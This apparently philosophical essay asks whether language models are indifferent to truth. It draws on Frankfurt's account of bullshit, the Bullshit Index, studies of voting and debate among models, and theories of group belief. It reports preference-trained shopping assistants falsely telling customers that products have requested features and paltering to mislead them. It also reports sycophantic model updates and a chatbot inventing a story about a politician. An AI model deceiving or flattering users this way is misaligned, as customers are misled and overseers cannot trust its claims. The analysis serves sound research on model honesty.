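The result depends on strict requirements. If honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, economists know of payment rules that balance. The conflict also disappears if one of the available answers can express all of the relevant truth.

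It is harder to see what the payments would be in a real network. Bidders may gain by misreporting because each has its own payoff, but training adjusts every component of a network to reduce the same overall error, so an attention head has no separate payoff that a false report could increase. One could interpret the payments as training penalties, but would then have to show that those penalties follow the auction's rules and ought to add up to zero. Without such a demonstration, the "agents" are a mathematical device, and the theorem puts no limit on trained networks.

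*Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a rival explanation of hallucination that involves no competition between components, but it doesn't respond to the view that components compete. According to the paper, models inevitably make errors when they can't distinguish false statements from facts, and the errors persist because most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The paper's explanation of where errors come from doesn't cover the test case, in which the model's internal state does distinguish the false statement from a true one, but the reward for guessing could still matter there.

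### Whether a feature casts a vote

A judge's vote counts under the rules of the court, and the judge casts it knowing this. When an outside observer finds a truth-tracking feature in a network, the network may not use it. If so, calling the feature "outvoted" mistakes the observer's discovery for an event in the model. This objection is more serious than any mismatch with the theorem's conditions, because it casts doubt on whether there are any votes to aggregate.

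Experiments that alter a feature can partly show whether it contributes to the answer. It does if changing it moves the margin and a random change of the same size doesn't. In Peng and Nuchged's speech models, information about emotion outside the readout mostly failed this test. The directions that made correct answers readable in Ruscio and Thompson's experiment seem to have passed it, though that result is provisional.

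The language of voting therefore suits variant (b) of the test case, where other influences outweigh the feature, but not variant (a), where the feature has no effect on the answer, like an engineer's unread report. In variant (c), the model uses the truth to work out what to conceal, so the feature's detection of a falsehood helps produce the false assertion. We could represent this as a vote with a negative weight, but it would be odd to say that the feature was outvoted.

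Removing a feature in these experiments changes the inputs to later components, so the change in the margin includes the effect of their changed outputs and may differ from the feature's own term in the sum.

A vote expresses a judgment about the question, whereas a change in the margin shows only that something had an influence. Rain on election day, for example, can change the result by keeping some people at home. A feature that reliably pushes the margin towards the truth is closer to a vote than the rain is, because its influence depends on the facts at issue. Further tests are needed to tell whether it amounts to a judgment or a belief, including steering experiments, in which researchers push a feature up or down and observe what else changes.

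### Groups of whole models

The objection mostly doesn't apply when the members of the group are complete language models. Each model can answer any question with an explicit yes or no, and a program can count the answers. Condorcet's jury theorem then seems to offer an easy way to get more accurate answers from imperfect models, by asking many times and taking the majority's answer.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. The yes-or-no questions covered general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training. Each model answered every question 25 times, and the researchers also pooled the models into groups that cast 125 votes. They compared majority voting with four other rules, including one that weighted votes by stated confidence. No rule consistently improved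 on a single answer, even with 25 times the computation.

On the factual questions, GPT-OSS-20B's single answers were right 74% of the time, and the majority answer among 25 was right 80% of the time. If the 25 answers had been independent, each with a 74% chance of being right, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time. A model asked the same question repeatedly mostly makes the same mistakes. Raising sampling randomness from one moderately high setting to another changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

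Using different models didn't solve the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, when several models were wrong about the same question, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Shared knowledge can't fully explain such agreement, because some pairs of models also agreed more than chance would predict when there was no question to answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. For some pairs, agreement reached 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. The models seem to share habits of response as well as beliefs about the world.

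One of the five rules is especially relevant to the test case because it is meant to find the right answer when only a minority knows it. Members predict the vote, and the rule chooses the answer that gets more support than they predicted. Suppose 80% of a crowd wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know that it isn't and expect 80% to get it wrong. The average prediction for "yes" is 92% but the actual vote is 80%, so "no" is more popular than expected, and the rule correctly chooses it. This works only if the people who know the truth also expect to be outvoted. The models didn't reliably show this pattern, and on the expert questions the rule usually chose the wrong answer.

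The experiment was small, with 100 questions in three of the sets and 35 in the expert set. The margin of error on a typical result was eight to ten percentage points, so the researchers could have missed modest gains. They expect polling to work better with models trained to differ from one another, or with an outside check such as a search tool.

Members of a group can also exchange arguments before they vote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about little-known science and technology. Humans or weaker models then judged the debates. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weighted voting among the human judges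 was 45.8% accurate before the debate and 65.3% accurate after. Discussion among the human judges after the debate did not raise their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Among model judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. In the group experiments, the researchers told some models to start from a true general belief and others from a false one. Neither voting nor increasing the number of judges from three to seven improved accuracy significantly, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The comparison with humans is uneven because a model that sticks to a false belief may just be following its instructions.

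Discussion did help when the panel contained different models. Accuracy in mixed panels of seven rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas in panels of seven copies of the same model it went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. Carro and colleagues report that in the mixed panels, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

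## What it means for a whole system to be indifferent to truth

A company is lying if it hides its engineers' finding that a product is unsafe. If its sales department says whatever sells and has never asked the engineers anything, the company is indifferent to the truth rather than lying. Several philosophers think language models are indifferent in the same way.

### The liar and the bullshitter

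In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshitting. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter ignores it, so what he says may turn out to be true. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and the town may be wonderful only because of its natural resources. He also doesn't care whether the audience believes it, as long as they think he is speaking sincerely.

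On Frankfurt's account, bullshitters must pretend to be sincere and hide what they are up to, though they need not deceive anyone about the facts or even about their own opinions. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as saying that the bullshitter tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". The politician, for example, wants votes but presents himself as describing the town. Other philosophers have offered counterexamples to every part of this account, and some instead define bullshitting as speaking without adequate evidence.

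In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater distinguished two kinds of bullshit so that they could apply the idea to chatbots. They define bullshit as anything a speaker says with indifference to its truth. It is hard if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft otherwise. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has a mind. If it has no attitudes, it has none toward the truth, which they count as indifference. If it does have something like intentions, those come from its being designed to produce convincing text. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it can intend to mislead anyone.

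Fisher doubts that lacking an attitude toward truth is enough to make something indifferent to it. Indifference may itself be a state of mind, as when someone considers a question and shrugs. Even if it isn't, only a speaker can be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" aren't greeting anyone, and a chatbot without a mind may not be saying anything either.

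Fisher's own definition is based on a model's procedure rather than its attitude. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true. In October 2023, she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. It invented a visit to the countryside in the summer of 1992, with photographers present. In November it answered the same prompt by saying that there was no record of the incident. Other users could still get the false story, so this may not have been a lasting improvement. Fisher thinks that a model that checked its answers against outside sources would no longer be bullshitting, even if the sources were poor and the answers wrong. A model that checked its answers and gave only the false ones wouldn't be bullshitting either, though it would be doing something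 close to lying.

This definition is hard to apply to the test case. Fisher wrote that, as far as anyone knew, language models don't assess the truth of their output, but a truth-tracking feature looks rather like an assessment. She also explains that the crucial issue is whether the available information constrains what the model says. If a feature marks a statement as false but doesn't affect the answer, the model has arguably assessed the statement without being constrained by the result. The model would then be indifferent to truth under her explanation but not under the definition. The explanation seems the better guide, since a company that commissions a safety report and never reads it is as careless as one that never commissioned a report.

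### Judging the text instead of the process

In 2025, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan proposed judging only what a model writes, not what happens inside it. Wyatt's *Output first* gives their three reasons. First, some models that developers have tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so total indifference can't explain why part of their output is bullshit. Second, comparing a model with a human bullshitter suggests that the model could have cared about the truth, which is highly contentious. Third, Hicks and his co-authors are committed to calling everything a chatbot writes bullshit, including its good answers.

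Wyatt illustrates this last point with two cases. In one, a user asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a topic in philosophy, and it lists five that don't exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds significant flaws that the author had missed. Only the list of articles seems to be bullshit. Wyatt therefore defines bullshit as an assertion that someone or something offers as a contribution to an inquiry but that furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

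This is a sensible way to decide whether a text is worth anything, but it doesn't show whether the system behind it is indifferent to truth. A false sentence is equally useless to the reader whether it is a lie, an honest mistake or a guess. Bullshit can even be accurate. Wyatt borrows an example from the philosopher Florian Cova, in which a waiter describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and brings sardines in oil. Whoever wrote the menu chose a name that fits the dish, and an experienced diner could have worked out what it meant.

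### From predicting text to ignoring truth

The case for calling models indifferent to truth usually starts from pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting the next token whether or not the text is true. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) replies that a system can track one thing by tracking another. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps us find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true.

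Training a model to predict text can strongly favour the truth. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of this country is" for many countries, with ten plausible cities for each. In 90% of the texts the next word is the correct city, and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine. Training penalises the model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that can't tell the cities apart gives each a probability of 10%, and its average penalty is 2.30. A model that gives the correct city 90% and splits the rest evenly has an average penalty of 0.54. Training will therefore push the model towards registering which city is correct.

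But the calculation depends on what people write. If 90% of the texts repeated a myth, it would favour the myth. The truth could still be useful for predicting other texts. For example, representing both the facts and the liar's departure from them helps a model predict what a liar in a novel will say. So training on prediction could produce the test case, in which a feature marks a statement as false and the output asserts it.

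Someone who thinks models are bullshitters can reply that human bullshitters also say many true things, because the truth is often convincing. Using the truth as a means, they can add, isn't the same as caring about it. This is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it has to give up the claim that the model's output has no connection with truth, and argue instead that the connection exists for the wrong reason.

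DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, bases the argument on the ratings used in later training, which favour confident answers over admissions of ignorance. He concludes that truth "carries no gradient", meaning that being right makes no difference to the score that training is meant to raise. In one of his examples, a commercial model told a user in October 2024 that it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo, then admitted when questioned that it had no access to the current time.

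There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that training on raters' preferences sometimes sacrifices truth for agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research which found that raters tend to favour answers that match a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes has this effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable. But accuracy can still affect an answer's score when the rater is able to check it. Raters do notice some errors, and a program that runs is more helpful than one that doesn't.

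The experiments in *RLHS* (2025) suggest that preference training doesn't have to leave truth out. Before evaluators rated a model's advice, the researchers showed them a simulation of what would happen if someone followed it. Models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate reactions, and user satisfaction stayed high. Both kinds of training reward whatever evaluators prefer, so much depends on what evaluators can find out before they give a rating.

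### Three senses of indifference

"Indifferent" has had at least three meanings in the arguments so far. To tell them apart, let A stand for the model asserting a statement, and let s be the output of the model's truth-tracking feature for that statement.

A model is statistically indifferent if it asserts statements that the feature marks as false just as often as those it marks as true:

P(A | s = true) = P(A | s = false)

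A model is causally indifferent if changing the feature would make no difference to what it asserts. Here "set" means that an experimenter changes the feature and leaves the prompt alone:

P(A | set s to true) = P(A | set s to false)

A model is instrumentally indifferent if its assertions depend on the truth only when that helps it achieve some other aim, such as approval. Equations of this kind can't capture instrumental indifference, because the definition concerns what the model would do if the truth stopped being useful.

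A model can be causally indifferent without being statistically indifferent. Suppose familiar wording makes a model more likely to assert a sentence and separately activates the feature. The model's assertions will then match the feature fairly well, although deleting the feature would not change them. The reverse is also possible. If a sales assistant tells the truth about phones and the exact opposite of the truth about televisions, its claims as a whole may be uncorrelated with the truth even though each claim depends on the truth.

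Whether a system counts as indifferent also depends on which part of its output we look at. The model that answered YES to every logic question is indifferent if we consider only its answers, but its margins were higher for valid conclusions. DeVilling imagines a model that gives 50 answers with an internal confidence of 70%, gets 35 of them right, and states all 50 without hedging. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the wording gives the user no reason to expect 15 errors.

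Causal indifference comes closest to the attitude of Frankfurt's bullshitter, who pays no attention to the truth. A system can be causally indifferent as a whole even if one of its parts tracks the truth well. Philosophers also apply the idea to human groups, as in Jennifer Lackey's work on group bullshit. Variant (a) of the test case describes causal indifference. Variant (c) does not, because the model uses the truth to work out what to conceal.

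Instrumental indifference is a much broader category. It includes the liar, who may consult the truth only to hide it, so it doesn't capture Frankfurt's distinction. It may also include a shop assistant who describes a vacuum cleaner accurately only because disappointed customers return things. This assistant sounds just like an honest one until a lie becomes profitable, so the way to detect instrumental indifference is to create situations where the truth conflicts with the other aim.

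### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a way to measure statistical indifference. For each statement, they record the model's belief p, a number from 0 to 1, and its claim y, which is 1 if the model presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. They then calculate

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim:

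r = [(mean belief when y = 1) − (mean belief when y = 0)] ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and q is the share of statements that the model presents as true.

Suppose a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 about four statements. If it says yes to the two it finds likely and no to the others, the mean beliefs are 0.85 and 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and q is 0.5. This gives r = 0.7 ÷ 0.354 × 0.5, or about 0.99, and an index of about 0.01. Other patterns of claims give the following results:

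| Claims, in order of belief | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| no, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| yes, yes, yes, yes | undefined | undefined |

An honest speaker and a consistent liar both get an index of 0.01, and the sign of r distinguishes them. The equal scores fit Frankfurt's view that the liar is guided by the truth.

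The other rows are harder to interpret. An index of 1 could belong to a model that ignores its beliefs, but the sales assistant that lies only about televisions would also answer "yes, no, no, yes" if the statements with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.1 were about televisions. The model with an index of 0.35 follows its beliefs exactly but has a low threshold for saying yes, such as 0.15. A model that always says yes has no index, because it presents no statements as false. This is unfortunate, since such a model looks like the clearest example of indifference.

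### The marketplace experiment

Liang and colleagues used the index to study what preference training does to a shopping assistant. The scenarios and the trained models came from the *RLHS* project, which involved several of the same researchers. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a customer chooses between three products and sees only their prices. The assistant also sees a list of the products' features, which may be incomplete. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen.

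For each scenario, the researchers made three versions of the cheapest product's description, in which the requested feature was present, absent or unspecified. They chose the cheapest product because customers would be happiest to hear that it had what they wanted, which gives an assistant trained to satisfy customers a reason to say so. Another language model then read each reply and recorded whether the assistant said the product had the feature. The table shows the share of replies in which the assistant said this, before and after preference training.

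| Requested feature | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training, both models usually told customers that the product had the feature even when the description they were given ruled it out. The Bullshit Index, calculated on the original scenarios, rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The models' measured beliefs had not deteriorated in the same way. Liang and colleagues therefore concluded that the training had made the models less committed to reporting the truth without confusing them about what it was.

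### Indifference or a lower threshold?

The trained models were less truthful, but they were not completely indifferent to truth. The researchers controlled whether the description listed the feature as present or absent, so any difference in the replies is an effect of that information. For Llama-3-8B after training, changing the feature from present to absent lowered the share of positive claims from 97.8% to 67.9% and raised the share of explicit denials from 1.2% to 25.8%.

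Much of the change may come from a lower threshold for claiming that a feature is present. We can estimate how much by assuming that the model's tendency to claim a feature follows a bell curve of the same width whether the feature is present or absent. The rates for Llama-3-8B then imply that its ability to tell present features from absent ones fell from an AUROC of about 0.95 before training to 0.86 after. On this assumption, the lower threshold alone would have raised false claims about absent features from 11.8% to about 53%, while the loss of discrimination alone would have raised them to about 21%.

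The index mixes these two changes. A hypothetical model whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and which outputs yes whenever its belief exceeds a threshold of 0.5, has an index of 0.13. If the threshold falls to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although the claims still depend only on the beliefs. That is a larger increase than the experiment's 0.285, so the experiment's result doesn't by itself show that the models had stopped using their beliefs.

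The customer is misled either way, and a speaker who says yes to anything with more than a 10% chance of being true shows little respect for the truth. But raising the threshold again could help only if the model's claims still follow its beliefs.

Liang and colleagues also asked a language model to look for kinds of misleading language in the replies. After training, unverified claims increased by 55.6% and paltering (using true statements to mislead) by 57.8%. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, Llama-3-8B correctly recommended a $302 vacuum that had one. After training, it recommended a $268 vacuum that "may meet your requirement" and praised it for being bagless, without mentioning that the description didn't specify the filter.

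Skilful paltering requires some sensitivity to the truth, because the speaker has to know which facts to leave out, so an increase in paltering fits instrumental indifference better than causal indifference. This is only weak evidence, since a model that had learned to praise cheap products might omit the same facts without singling them out. People also find these categories hard to apply, and when ten people judged each reply, their agreement was only slightly better than chance. The language model still matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the category.

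### Beliefs read from another answer

The index's accuracy depends on how well it measures belief. To measure the shopping assistant's belief, the researchers asked it whether the product had the feature, told it to reply with "1" for yes or "2" for no, and recorded the probability it gave to the first token. This probability is also an output of the model, so it can have the same kind of bias as the all-YES model's answers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

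The index compares a model's answer to a researcher's blunt question with what it tells a customer. The MASK benchmark makes a similar comparison. A mismatch is useful to know about, but it doesn't show that the model has an internal state that conflicts with its claim. The model must also answer the researcher's question yes or no even when the description doesn't specify the feature, and the index has no value of y for an assistant that honestly says it doesn't know.

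The figures for absent features don't depend on this measure. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to detect statements that a model believes to be false, calls a falsehood contextual when the conversation contains enough evidence to establish what the model believes. The assistant had a description saying that the product lacked the feature, so we can identify the false claim by comparing its reply with the description. We don't need the blunt question, though we still have to assume that the model took in the description. For unspecified features, the reply reveals an unsupported claim, which the model may not have believed to be false.

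The index is least informative where Liang and colleagues applied it to larger commercial models. GPT-4o scored 0.987 and GPT-4o-mini 0.952, both close to total indifference, but the scenarios make these scores hard to interpret. Each scenario contained an unwelcome fact, such as an investment fund's high risk, and y recorded whether the assistant disclosed it. An ideal assistant would disclose the fact every time, so y would never vary and the index would be undefined. If the models nearly always believed the facts they had just read, their beliefs would also vary too little to show much about whether disclosure depended on belief. The published correlations also appear to contain an error. They are −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.13 for GPT-4o, which would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87. The published indices fit −0.048 and −0.013, so the decimal points are probably in the wrong place.

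The models in the training experiment had only 7 and 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Their training also rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, a much narrower goal than developers normally set for a general assistant. No one appears to have published a replication on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it isn't known whether current training methods have the same effect. *Confidently Deceptive*, a study from July 2026, comes close in one respect. It prompts models to give false answers, then asks them separately how defensible the answer is and how likely it is to be true. This distinguishes commitment from belief more carefully than a single confidence rating would, but both ratings still come from the model's own output.

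A stronger replication would train a current model on immediate satisfaction and measure its belief with a probe fitted to its internal states. Researchers could then alter the feature the probe found and see whether the model's claims changed. If the claims changed as much after training as before, the training would have shifted the threshold without changing the feature's influence.

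## Theories of group belief and what each says about a model

The Bullshit Index compares a model's claims with its beliefs, so it is only as reliable as our way of telling what the model as a whole believes. Philosophers face the same problem with companies, juries and governments. People say that a company believed its product was dangerous, and a court may have to decide whether it did, but a company has no brain to examine. The main theories of group belief differ over whether to look at the members' own beliefs, what the members agree to, or how the organisation works as a whole.

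### What most members believe

On the summative account, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, take the name from the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws just means that all or most industrial workers are. Pettigrew (2021), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, thinks the account works well when we only want to summarize opinion, as in "In 1916, Russia believed that Rasputin was dishonest".

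But groups also take positions that none of their members hold. Jennifer Lackey, in Oxford University Press's *Group belief*, describes a philosophy department choosing a graduate student. Everyone agrees to treat Jane Smith as the most qualified applicant. Nobody thinks she is, but they all expect the administration to approve her. The department then tells administrators that she is the best candidate and tries hard to recruit her. Many philosophers conclude that the department believes she is the best, since this seems the most natural explanation of what it does. The summative account implies that the department doesn't believe this, because none of its members do.

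### What the members commit themselves to

Margaret Gilbert argues that a group's belief depends on what its members have agreed to rather than on what they privately think. Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, called this the joint acceptance model. In one of her examples, Joe greets Karen with "Lovely day!" and Karen, wanting to be agreeable, says "Yes, indeed!" When Fred then grumbles about the weather, Karen can properly answer "We think it's a lovely day", whatever she and Joe each privately think.

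Gilbert explains this with a joint commitment. Joe and Karen have each openly shown that they are ready to commit the two of them together, and neither can now cancel the commitment alone. They are committed to believing "as a body" that the day is lovely, which means imitating, in relevant situations, a single person who believes it. Karen may still say that she personally finds it chilly. But if she flatly denied that it was a lovely day, Joe would be entitled to rebuke her. Gilbert and Pilchman count this entitlement in the account's favour, because merely happening to share an opinion doesn't give two people the right to rebuke each other for denying it.

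Raimo Tuomela adapted the idea to organisations by requiring acceptance only from the operative members, those whose positions give them a say, such as a company's directors. Ball points out in *Critical Notice*, a review of Lackey's book on groups, that two companies with the same staff holding the same opinions may believe different things if the chief executive of one is a junior employee in the other.

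Critics of Gilbert reply that her account describes acceptance rather than belief. We can accept a claim for practical reasons, as a lawyer does when he defends the innocence of a client he believes is guilty, but we can't simply decide to believe it. Kocourek asks how a group's members could commit themselves to believing something when an individual can't.

Gilbert and Pilchman answer with the example of six strangers in a train compartment. One says that it's far too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. On Gilbert's account, the six now collectively believe this. But they weren't a group until they agreed, so no group existed that could have decided to accept the claim. The example shows at most that groups don't always choose such beliefs. A group that already exists may still be able to choose one, and that possibility causes trouble when a group lies.

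### The argument from lies and bullshit

Lackey's main argument against joint acceptance uses a slightly fictionalised version of the tobacco company Philip Morris.

1. All the directors believe, on the basis of extensive scientific evidence, that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer.
2. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position is that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful.
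3. If a group believes whatever its members jointly accept, the company now believes its official position.
4. A group lies only if it states something that it believes to be false.
5. So when the company publishes this position in its advertisements, it isn't lying.

Lackey thinks the company is obviously lying, and concludes that joint acceptance can't be what makes something a group's belief. *Group Belief: Lessons from Lies and Bullshit* extends the argument to bullshit. If joint acceptance were enough for belief, a company that adopts whatever position sells, without caring whether it is true, would also believe that position, and its sales talk would count as sincere.

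She also objects that joint acceptance makes belief too sensitive to circumstances. Suppose a group has to predict the winner of a horse race that is about to start. Most members rank the horses Cisco, Jasper, Whiskey, and the rest rank them in the opposite order. With no time to argue, they settle on Jasper, who is nobody's favourite. With more time, the majority would have persuaded the others to back Cisco. Pettigrew finds this less troubling than Lackey does, because individuals also form different beliefs when they are rushed.

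Ball finds the argument from lies more persuasive, but only as a reason to have at least one account of group belief that makes sense of lying. He also accepts that a theory should distinguish a group's lies from its sincere statements, but points out that a theory could do this without requiring any member to hold the group's belief.

### What the organisation represents and acts on

List and Pettit's account, which we can call functional, treats a well-organised group as an agent in its own right and doesn't require members to share the group's belief. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that encode its goals, and a capacity to pursue those goals in line with its representations. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. A company can meet the same conditions through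 its committees and procedures.

List argues that such beliefs are real because social scientists need them to explain what firms and states do. If our best explanations of something's behaviour require us to attribute a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. The pedestrians on a street at one moment don't qualify, since treating them as a single agent would explain nothing.

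This approach makes sense of a university that pays women less and promotes them less often, although few people there think women's work is worth less. Pettigrew suggests its rules and practices may together play the role that such a belief would play in a person. In Ball's more innocent example, an organisation has a written policy for a rare situation, but its author has left, and nobody still there has read it or has a view about what to do. If the situation arises, the members will look up the policy and follow it. The organisation arguably already has a belief about what to do, because the policy is ready to guide its actions.

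Lackey objects to a version of this approach, which she attributes to Pettit, on which a group believes a conclusion if a majority of its operative members accept each of its premises. A tobacco company might have three directors who agree that smoking is safe if and only if it doesn't cause lung cancer, emphysema or heart disease. Each director thinks smoking causes exactly one of these diseases, and each names a different one. So for each disease, two of the three directors think smoking doesn't cause it. The company would then believe that smoking is safe, although every director thinks it isn't, as in the discursive dilemma. Lackey would call it a lie if the company advertised that smoking is safe.

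Pettigrew thinks the answer depends on how confident the members are. He replaces the directors with the scientific committee of a public health body, whose members rule out a danger only if they are more than 95% sure. Each is 99% sure that smoking doesn't cause two of the diseases and 93% sure about the third. The group's average confidence is then

(99% + 99% + 93%) ÷ 3 = 97%

for each disease. No member can be more than 93% sure that smoking is safe, but the group's confidence could be anywhere from 91% to 97%, depending on how the risks are related. If they are independent, it is 0.97³, or about 91%, which is too low for belief. If they are closely linked, it could exceed 95%, and the committee could sincerely call smoking safe. The premise-based version implies that the group believes smoking is safe in both cases, so Pettigrew rejects it for ignoring degrees of confidence.

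Another version of the functional account bases group belief on how the whole organisation behaves. If the tobacco company insured itself against lawsuits from smokers and paid for research into safer cigarettes, this would be evidence that it believed smoking was dangerous, whatever it advertised.

### Lackey's alternative

Lackey's own theory, the Group Agent Account, ties a group's belief to its members' beliefs but adds a condition about their reasons. As quoted by Nagel (2023), in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, it says that a group believes p if and only if:

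- a "significant percentage" of its operative members believe p, and
- adding together the bases of those beliefs produces a set that is not "substantively incoherent".

The definition sets no exact percentage, but one sceptic doesn't prevent a university department from believing something. Under this definition, Philip Morris counts as a liar because its directors all believe, on the same evidence, that smoking is dangerous. Agreeing on a different official position doesn't change this.

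The second condition excludes groups whose members agree for conflicting reasons. Lackey argues that such a group couldn't respond sensibly to new evidence, because the same discovery might support the belief on some members' reasoning and undermine it on others'.

Pettigrew argues against Lackey's condition with the example of another tobacco company. All eleven of its directors believe that smoking causes cancer. Six correctly remember reading that tobacco contains chemical A, which causes cancer in one kind of tissue. The other five misremember the research and blame chemical B, which they think affects a different tissue. Each camp rejects the other's explanation. If the board announces that tobacco doesn't cause cancer, it is surely lying, but on Lackey's account it doesn't hold the belief that tobacco causes cancer.

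Nagel also doubts the condition. An anti-vaccine group might insist that a vaccine doesn't prevent serious illness. Half its members might think the manufacturer faked the data, and the other half that the vaccine works but the illness isn't serious. The shared conclusion would still explain what the group does, such as expelling anyone who denies it. Nagel suggests calling the group's belief irrational instead of denying that it exists, as we do when one person holds a belief on conflicting grounds.

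Her other example is about the first condition. Philip Morris could add people to its board who sincerely think smoking is harmless, until the informed directors were a negligible minority. The company might then believe its own advertisements, but it would be no less responsible for them. Nagel argues that if responsibility can survive a complete change of belief, our intuitions about responsibility may be a poor guide to what a group believes. Developers could similarly train a model until it lost its truth-tracking feature. Its answers would then no longer contradict what it registered as true, but they would be no more accurate.

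Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, worries that Lackey's theory still lets companies escape blame. In one example, a drug company's representative has to guess whether an opioid pill is safe when crushed, and says it is. The directors know from confidential tests that it isn't safe, but don't know that anyone is saying otherwise. On many theories of group intention, the company didn't intend to deceive, so by Lackey's definition it didn't lie. This would hold even if an executive had kept the representative uninformed for that purpose.

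Lackey could reply that a group can intend something its members are unaware of. But she allows a group's assertions, though not its beliefs, to differ from those of its members because one person can speak for another but can't believe for them. Hyska points out that one person can't intend for another either.

Hyska also shows that on this account a group can be wrong about its own beliefs. Suppose each director knows about the tests but thinks the others don't. The company then believes the pill is unsafe, but apparently also believes that it believes the pill is safe. If something similar can happen in a model, its answers about its own beliefs could be wrong even without any intent to deceive.

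### Knowledge that no member has

Alexander Bird goes further than most of these philosophers by claiming that a group can know something that no member is aware of. Povich defends this claim in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, using Bird's examples of two scientists. Dr Q. makes a discovery but dies without publishing it, so the scientific community never knows it. Dr N. publishes her result in a reputable journal, but after her death everyone forgets it. Bird holds that the community still knows the result because the paper is available to any scientist who needs it.

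Bird requires the group to produce statements, to have mechanisms such as peer review that make those statements more likely to be true, and to use those statements in its actions or further inquiries, so a notebook full of guesses wouldn't qualify.

Lackey objects that knowing something should make it rational to act on it. A group acts through its members, and if none of them remembers Dr N.'s result, they would need luck to approve a drug that depends on it.

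She makes the same point with a United Nations commission whose 47 members enter population data into a computer, which calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this finding to the *New York Times*. No member of the commission is aware of it. If they had to vote on more funding for programmes for Latinos, they would see no reason to support it, so the commission's supposed knowledge would not affect the vote.

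Povich replies that acting on knowledge differs from merely acting in accordance with it. Someone who knows a fact may state it for an unrelated reason, which would be irrational but wouldn't show that they lacked the knowledge. The community would act on Dr N.'s result if an automated system found her paper, checked its statistics and used it to recommend a drug, and an official then approved the drug with a click.

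Hiller and Randall (2022) argue in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* that the vote is the wrong test. On the warship USS Palau, each member of the navigation team has a piece of information, and together they steer the ship successfully, though none of them knows its location. Asking the crew members where they are would reveal nothing about what the crew as a whole knows. Likewise, the commission could use its knowledge by deciding in advance to vote according to the computer's result.

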